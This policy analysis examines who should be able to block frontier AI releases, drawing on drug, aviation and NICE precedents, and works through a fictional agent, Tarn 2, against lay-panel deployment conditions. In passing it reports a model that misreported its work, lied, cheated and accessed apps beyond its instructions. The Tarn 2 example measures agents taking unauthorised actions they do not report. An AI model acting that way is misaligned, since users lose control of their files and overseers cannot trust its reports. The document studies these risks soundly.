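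The main objection is that judges know little about AI. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no technical staff would decide from scratch a question that the evaluator and the department might have spent months on. Courts can appoint experts and can issue emergency orders within days, so the problem is manageable. But a judge could use those same experts to check whether a regulator's decision was reasonable, which is easier than making the decision.

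Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft requires judges to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. Anthropic could answer, and would be partly right, that the harm from release is already part of the case because the government has to prove a risk of catastrophe before the judge weighs anything. But American courts ordinarily weigh the harm on both sides before they grant a temporary injunction, and the draft as reported lists only one side. A judge who found the risk real but fairly small would be explicitly instructed to count a developer's lost sales, with no similar instruction to count the possible victims.

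The threshold matters more than the wording of the test. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its work and went beyond its instructions. Nobody has suggested that it posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, so if OpenAI had decided to release it anyway, the government probably couldn't have stopped the release under Anthropic's draft. The draft would therefore leave decisions like that one with the developer, which is what Jackson objects to.

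The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them, and prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is today. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

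### Comparison with drug and aviation regulators

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends similar formal arrangements for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up. Drug and aircraft regulators can also keep a product off the market until they approve it, a power that none of the AI laws provides.

An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and works for a stated purpose, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. A developer may release a frontier model even when the evidence about it is unclear, and under Anthropic's draft the government has to prove that the developer shouldn't. Evidence about new models is usually incomplete, so the outcome often depends on who has to prove the case.

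The comparison has limits. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it, and a frontier model would be out of date by then. A model also lacks a drug's single purpose, so a licensing authority would have to use narrow tests for catastrophic risks or let its officials decide with little guidance. The executive order does provide for a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, though only for hacking. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this test as part of what a mandatory system would need, even though the order rejects an "FDA for AI".

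A regulator with strong powers can still fail, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can use it, but it had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees. They didn't fully inform the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane in March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than many other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

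The FAA's power to refuse was of little use before the crashes because the agency depended on Boeing's account of the plane. After the crashes that power was decisive, since Boeing couldn't put the plane back into service by announcing that it had fixed the software. AI developers have recently invited outside assessors to work inside their companies. Unlike the Boeing engineers, who worked for Boeing, these assessors don't work for the developer, but they do depend on it for access. OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-6.1 Astra's successor was ready, unless the unpublished federal review played a part.

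### Legislatures advised by citizens

A legislature has the best claim to decide whether a model is worth its risks, because that decision involves values, and voters can remove the legislators who make it. Citizens' panels can add reasons from people who have studied the subject and have no commercial interest in it. Americans seem willing to accept some delay. In a poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if AI developed more slowly. The question was about standards, so the result doesn't show whom people would trust with a veto.

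Legislatures are too slow to judge individual models, and their members know little about the models. Legislatures can also ignore their advisers, as the Danish parliament ignored several panels. So a legislature would do better to decide in advance which grounds justify a refusal and who applies them. The European Union did this when it banned certain uses of AI and gave the Commission its powers over models. A citizens' panel could advise the legislature on how much job loss or risk of catastrophe should justify a refusal.

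Congress can act against a single product if it has enough time. In 2024 it passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. A legislature's refusal therefore depends on an executive willing to enforce it.

### More than one veto

Since each body has different weaknesses, it is tempting to give all of them a veto. Suppose that each one would wrongly allow 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If there are $n$ vetoes, the share of dangerous models that get through and the share of safe models held back are

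$$0.2^{\,n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

If two parties can each veto a release, 4% of dangerous models get through and 19% of safe ones are blocked. Giving five parties a veto stops almost all dangerous models but also blocks 41% of safe ones.

In practice the gain in safety would be smaller, because evaluators, regulators and judges would all rely largely on evidence from the developer. If that evidence omitted a fault, they would probably all miss it. A second veto is therefore worth most when its holder can get information independently. Guaranteed access for evaluators could do more for safety than a third or fourth body with the power to refuse.

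It also makes sense to give the bodies different jobs. The developer can refuse a release for any reason. A regulator can refuse one for reasons that the legislature has written into law after hearing from citizens. The regulator uses evidence from evaluators with secure access, and a court can then check whether the regulator followed the law.

Court review of a regulator's decisions tends to protect developers better than the public. A company whose model the regulator blocks would normally be able to appeal. But since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Unless Congress wrote a right of appeal into the statute, people who thought the regulator should have blocked a model would usually have no way to challenge its decision not to act.

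## How a frontier model evaluation could include a deployment decision

Whoever can refuse a release still needs a way to turn test results into a decision. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call evaluation "decisional" because a result can lead to approval, withdrawal or escalation. But they add that evaluation enforces limits set by a separate risk assessment. So somebody has to decide before testing starts which results would block the release.

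Two published designs cover parts of this work. One helps public agencies discuss a proposed AI tool, and the other helps policymakers decide how to respond to an AI system.

### The Situate AI Guidebook

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) offers American public agencies questions to discuss before they build or adopt an AI tool. The guidebook cites a Michigan agency that used fraud-detection software for over two years before realising that the software had wrongly flagged more than 90% of its cases.

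Four of the 19 agencies the researchers contacted took part, along with three community advocacy groups. The 32 participants were seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each participant first suggested questions without seeing anyone else's, then commented on the growing list. The final list has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency would run the tool.

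One question is what problems the tool would create elsewhere if it did its job perfectly. Participants had run into such problems. For example, leaders at one agency wanted an algorithm to find fraud that nobody yet suspected, and a developer realised that it would produce more referrals than staff could investigate.

The proposed procedure has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites suitable people. Social and legal questions need a more varied group than questions about data.
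2. The group discusses a shortlist of questions, adds others if it wishes, and notes disagreements.
3. The facilitator writes a report containing the recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks, and the main counter-arguments with the group's answers.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments at meetings and online, and says how it will respond.

Kawakami and colleagues originally required the group to reach consensus, but dropped the requirement because participants thought it impractical and unnecessary. Writing down the counter-arguments is a good substitute because it shows readers what the group disagreed about.

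The public, however, comments only after the group has made its recommendation. One community advocate described the risk of asking late: "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". The agencies planned to try the guidebook, but the paper reports no results. On their project page, Kawakami and colleagues call the first version a work in progress. The guidebook's questions, like a need test, suit a buyer with one job in mind better than a developer.

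A later guide for agencies, CDT's *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), starts with the agency's most pressing problems instead of a proposed tool. Staff think of possible solutions, check whether AI is a viable one, compare it with the alternatives, and explain their decision to the public. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.)

### Fourie's deliberative framework

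Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, wants policymakers to consider how an AI system could benefit society as well as what could go wrong. Fourie defines benefit in terms of freedom. Freedom as capability covers people's own ability to act, which depends on things like health and education. Freedom as opportunity covers their circumstances, such as whether they can find decent work. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals provide a starting list of topics.

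The process has three "spaces", which are really stages:

| Space | What participants do | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinative | Set the scope, choose participants, agree the rules and appoint facilitators | Terms of reference, a map of interested groups, a process charter |
| Communicative | Learn about the system, agree definitions and judge its effects | A briefing, working definitions, a log of arguments |
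| Decision | Check that the process was fair, combine the judgments, decide and report | A fairness note, a decision record with dissent, a public report |

Participants include policymakers, the system's developers, people it affects, and experts who don't work for the developer. Interpreters explain technical points and help affected people express their views. In the communicative space, participants judge the system's effect on each topic along a scale from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables". The policymakers then apply the decision rule they agreed on at the start, such as consensus or a majority vote.

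Agreeing on the rule first prevents anyone from switching to a majority vote after seeing which side is ahead. But the framework has no method for weighing a gain in education against a loss of work. Affected people join by answering an open invitation, which favours those who belong to organised groups. Fourie says the framework is "not a benchmarking or certification tool", and reports no trial of it.

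### Lay advice prepared in advance

Both designs gather people to discuss a particular system, which may take longer than a release schedule allows. NICE, the institute that assesses treatments for England's health service, obtained lay people's views before it needed them.

According to NICE, its experts can make scientific judgments but have "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values". In 2002 it therefore set up a Citizens Council. Members served for three years, and a third retired each year. Haslam (2016) explains in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* that the council had 30 members and advised on general moral questions. According to NICE, it had no direct part in guidance on individual treatments. Its views went into a guide for the committees that worked on such guidance, and NICE says the guide helped them resolve uncertainty in the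 evidence.

The arrangement separates two jobs that a consensus conference combines. Lay people decide what matters, and specialists later apply their conclusions to each case. The specialists can work quickly because the slow work of deciding what matters is already done. But the council only advised NICE. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011) point out in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* that the guide's values were ultimately those NICE's board endorsed.

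### An illustrative example: conditions for a fictional model

Tarn 2 and all the figures for it are fictional. It's a frontier model, an AI agent that can operate office software for its users. The developer's previous model, Tarn 1, only answers questions. In the country where the developer wants to release Tarn 2, a regulator can refuse a release for reasons the legislature has approved.

In February, six months before Tarn 2 is ready, a panel of 24 lay people finishes its work on agents that act in other people's software. The panel defines an overstep as an action that the user didn't authorise, and is most worried about oversteps that the agent doesn't report. It proposes five standing conditions, which the legislature adopts for one year:

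1. For public access, testers must be 95% confident that the agent makes no more than one unreported overstep per 1,000 tasks. The limit is five per 1,000 if trained staff check the agent's work and can undo it.
2. The agent must save ordinary users time compared with the tools they already have.
3. If the central estimate of job losses in any occupation is above 5% over two years, the legislature must approve public access.
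4. The developer may not publish the weights if the model, without its safeguards, is clearly better at hacking than any model people can already download.
5. Nobody may use the agent to decide about welfare, schooling or care unless the person concerned can insist on a human.

The first four conditions depend on evidence about the model or its effects. The fifth restricts customers, so it goes into the terms of use regardless of the test results.

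In August the regulator and the developer sign a test plan. It specifies 6,000 simulated office tasks, a trial with 400 office workers, 50 hacking exercises, and an estimate of job losses by independent economists. It also allows one more round of 24,000 tasks if the first is inconclusive. Further attempts would make it easier to pass by chance. A model exactly at the public limit would pass the first test about 2% of the time, but it would have a 16% chance of passing at least once if the developer could run that test ten times.

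The workers need access to Tarn 2 before anyone has approved it, so the plan treats their trial as closely supervised research. Norway exempted field trials of modified crops from its social criteria for a similar reason.

### The results and the options

Tarn 2 makes four unreported oversteps in 6,000 tasks, or 0.67 per 1,000. Four is a small number, so the true rate could easily be higher. If the expected number of oversteps in 6,000 tasks is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing four or fewer is

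$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 9.15, so testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1.53 per 1,000. Tarn 2 meets the condition for supervised use but not the one for public access.

This calculation accounts only for chance variation in the sample, and not for other errors. For example, the model might behave better in a test than in an office. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for such errors, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers often leave these margins out.

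In the trial, workers using Tarn 2 save 2.6 hours a week compared with workers using Tarn 1 (95% interval 1.1 to 4.1 hours). Workers using Tarn 2 also catch nine in ten of the oversteps that testers plant. The economists expect Tarn 2 to eliminate 3% of customer support jobs over two years (range 1% to 7%). Without safeguards, Tarn 2 completes 31 of the 50 hacking exercises (62%, interval 48% to 74%), compared with 12 for the best downloadable model (24%, interval 14% to 37%).

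The regulator's staff compare each deployment option with no release. They assume that each user would run 25 tasks per week, and that the model would have 10,000 users if released to partner organisations and two million if released publicly.

| Option | Gain over no release | Added risk | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | None, since people keep Tarn 1 | None from Tarn 2 | Not applicable |
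| Internal use only | Faster work for the developer | Oversteps in the developer's systems, and faster development of a successor | Not covered |
| Selected partners | 26,000 hours a week | About 17 oversteps a week that staff miss, or 38 at the upper limit | Met |
| Public access | 5.2 million hours a week, if the trial is typical | About 33,000 unreported oversteps a week, or 76,000 at the upper limit | Not met |
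| Open weights | The same, and anyone can adapt the model | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Not met |

The public limit looks strict given the figures in the table. Public access would save about 156 hours for each unreported overstep, or 29 hours if both estimates are at their pessimistic ends. If a typical overstep takes its victim an hour to put right, a simple comparison of hours saved and lost favours release.

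The panel could answer that the people whose files an agent alters are often not the people who save time, and that an average doesn't show the rare overstep that deletes a clinic's records. Still, a later panel might raise or lower the limit after seeing the figures. Even one overstep per 1,000 tasks would mean 50,000 oversteps a week, which sounds worse than the rate does.

The staff also need a rule for combining the conditions. Here, failing any one condition rules out an option, however well the model does on the others. Ziosi and colleagues describe an alternative from older industries, where a risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere offsets it. They say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole frontier model unacceptable. The stricter rule is easier to check and harder to bargain over, but it can block a model with large benefits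 because of a narrow failure.

### The decision and what would change it

The regulator's board publishes this record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Partner access for six months, public access delayed, open weights refused |
| Who decided | The board, by four votes to one, on 12 October |
| Dissent on the board | One member would allow public access, because the measured rate is below the limit and delay costs users millions of hours |
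| Dissent on the panel | Five of the 24 members wanted no public access for such agents at any error rate |
| What would reopen it | The further round of tests, a new version or tool, or an audit that finds more than 40 missed oversteps a week at the partners |
| Expiry | Partner access ends after six months unless the board votes to renew it |

Because of the expiry date, temporary access can't become permanent without another decision. The five panel members' objection also stays visible alongside the agreed conditions.

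Small changes in the evidence would change the outcome. If Tarn 2 had made one unreported overstep in 6,000 tasks instead of four, the upper limit would have been 0.79 per 1,000 and the board could have allowed public access in October. The board could also allow public access if Tarn 2 makes 16 unreported oversteps in 24,000 tasks in the further round. The measured rate would still be 0.67 per 1,000, but the combined total would be 20 oversteps in 30,000 tasks, which would lower the upper limit to 0.97.

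A different condition could have the same effect. If the panel had applied its limit to the measured rate instead of the upper bound, Tarn 2 would have passed the first time. If the panel had applied the 5% limit on job losses to the top of the economists' range, which was 7%, the decision on public access would go to the legislature even after a successful second round of tests. Lay people can reasonably help decide how cautious to be with uncertain evidence, because that is partly a question of values.

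### Which parts have precedents

People have tried most of the components of this procedure separately, usually outside AI.

| Component | Closest precedent | Still untried |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether to build before building | Public agencies helped write the Situate questions | Kawakami and colleagues report no finished pilot |
| Standing advice from lay people | NICE's Citizens Council | Binding lay conditions for frontier models |
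| Comparison with no action | American environmental impact statements | A published comparison of all the options for a frontier model |
| Access in stages | Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models | Stages that depend on conditions set outside the company |
| Refusal before sale | Drug and aircraft regulators | A standing legal veto over frontier releases |
| Reasons published with dissent | Appeal courts | Fourie's framework, which has no reported trial |

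Nobody appears to have run the whole sequence for a frontier model, and success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another. NICE's committees, for example, compare treatments for known conditions, often with data from clinical trials, and usually have months to do it.

### Short release cycles and unforeseen uses

Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. A consensus conference takes at least six months to organise, so holding one for each model would be too slow. Setting deployment conditions for a whole class of models largely solves this problem, since a new version then only needs new tests.

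But the class may become outdated. A panel that met to discuss chatbots wouldn't have considered agents that break into other companies' computers. The Tarn 2 conditions therefore last one year. If a model doesn't fit an existing class, a regulator could also limit access to selected partners until a panel has considered it. A standing panel with rotating members could meet sooner than a new one, although long-serving members may come to think like the specialists who brief them.

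Unforeseen uses are harder to address. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. They also warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. One response is to set conditions on what a model can access, such as bank accounts or medical records, because there are fewer kinds of access than uses. Another is to leave some of the decision to the organisations that use the model, since they know the job and the people involved. The release decision would then determine who may have the model, and each hospital or school would decide whether to use it for a particular task.

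This works only if something prompts the hospital or school to decide. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that staff can obtain free or cheap AI tools without the checks that normally accompany a purchase. Whether a tool is reviewed should therefore depend on what staff will use it for, not on its price.

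### Evidence that outsiders can't see

A public panel can't study an unrepaired security flaw or a working recipe for a weapon, and companies have trade secrets to protect. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how to give outside assessors deep access without enabling misuse or leaks is an open problem.

The Tarn 2 panel avoids most of this difficulty because it never needs the secret evidence. It can decide, without seeing the exercises, that a model shouldn't be clearly better at hacking than what people can already download. Evaluators with security clearance then run the exercises and publish the scores but not the methods. The public still has to trust these evaluators, but a second team could repeat a sample of the tests, and the regulator could seal the full file and publish it once the information is no longer dangerous.

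Evidence can be hard for lay people to follow even when it isn't secret. The Social Agency, which ran a public dialogue for NICE over four workshops, said its core challenge was making a highly technical subject accessible. A panel on AI agents would face the same problem with error rates and confidence limits. Stating the rates as weekly numbers would help, as long as the panel sees the benefits in the same form.

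Outsiders may not know a model exists. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the public knows much less about decisions on internal use than about public releases, and some researchers suggest that proper internal controls may be largely absent. In the example, the developer's staff could have used Tarn 2 for months before the regulator's tests, and none of the panel's five conditions would have stopped them.

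The procedure therefore needs an earlier decision, made when training ends, with its own conditions on monitoring and on using the model to build a successor. Anthropic is trying a waiting period after training, which would leave time for this decision. A developer would also have to tell the regulator before a large training run, so that the regulator knows about the model in time to review it.

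### Competitors and open weights

Refusing to release a model prevents less harm if a rival soon sells something similar. Suppose Tarn 2 stays off public sale for 26 weeks, but another company launches a comparable agent after four weeks and wins the same customers. The refusal then prevents about 133,000 unreported oversteps instead of 867,000. The comparison should therefore estimate outcomes both when one developer withholds its model and when no such product is on the market.

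Which estimate to use depends on who decides. A developer acting alone can't prevent its rival's launch, but a regulator with power over both companies can, and it should assume that its rules will hold. Otherwise it could excuse every release on the grounds that another would follow. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A common limit for AI would keep companies from gaining an advantage inside the country by ignoring it, but foreign developers could still release their systems elsewhere.

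The panel's condition on open weights has a related weakness. It compares Tarn 2 with models people can already download, so it becomes looser whenever another developer publishes a more dangerous model. A fixed limit on hacking ability would prevent this. But if people can already download an equally capable model, refusing to publish Tarn 2's weights may protect very little.

Publishing weights also rules out correcting a mistake. Suppose that six more months of testing would reveal whether the weights are safe to publish, that the chance they are safe is $q$, and that waiting costs $c$ if they are. Let $H$ be the harm from publishing unsafe weights. Waiting is better if

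$$(1-q)\,H > q\,c$$

If there is a 95% chance that the weights are safe, the developer should wait when the possible harm from releasing them is more than 19 times the harm from the delay. This is likely to be true for a catastrophic risk, but it may not be for a small model with modest abilities, and researchers who need the weights would then lose six months for little reason.

Testing a model before releasing its weights may not show whether the release is safe, because other people will modify the model after they download it. Ziosi and colleagues report that users can often recover dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a trained model. Filtering such material out of the training data looks more durable for complex scientific knowledge, though not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer that hopes to publish weights may therefore need to plan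 for their release before training, well before the usual release review.

### Consultation that can't change the result

Participants can follow every step of a procedure and still have no influence. In 2008, NICE's Citizens Council advised against giving severe illness extra weight in the formula for quality-adjusted life years, preferring that committees use their judgment. In 2022, NICE added severity to the calculation anyway, and it now multiplies the benefit of some treatments by up to 1.7. NICE may have had good reasons for doing so 14 years later, but the council had no power to make NICE follow its advice.

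Frontier developers have mostly not asked the public what levels of risk it finds acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that Google DeepMind had done so when it set its thresholds.

The Tarn 2 panel has more influence because the legislature adopted its conditions before anyone knew which products they would affect. A legislature could still reject a panel's conditions. A law requiring it to publish an answer to each one would help voters see what it had rejected and why. A developer whose model had failed might also lobby to weaken the conditions, but it would have less to gain if changes applied only to models tested after the next panel had met.

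The regulator could also publish a yearly list of the releases that the conditions delayed, limited or blocked. An empty list wouldn't prove that the conditions were useless, because developers may have improved their models to pass, and the regulator could ask them for evidence of that. If the list stays empty for several years and developers have no such evidence, the regulator should either give the panel more influence or stop taking up its members' time.
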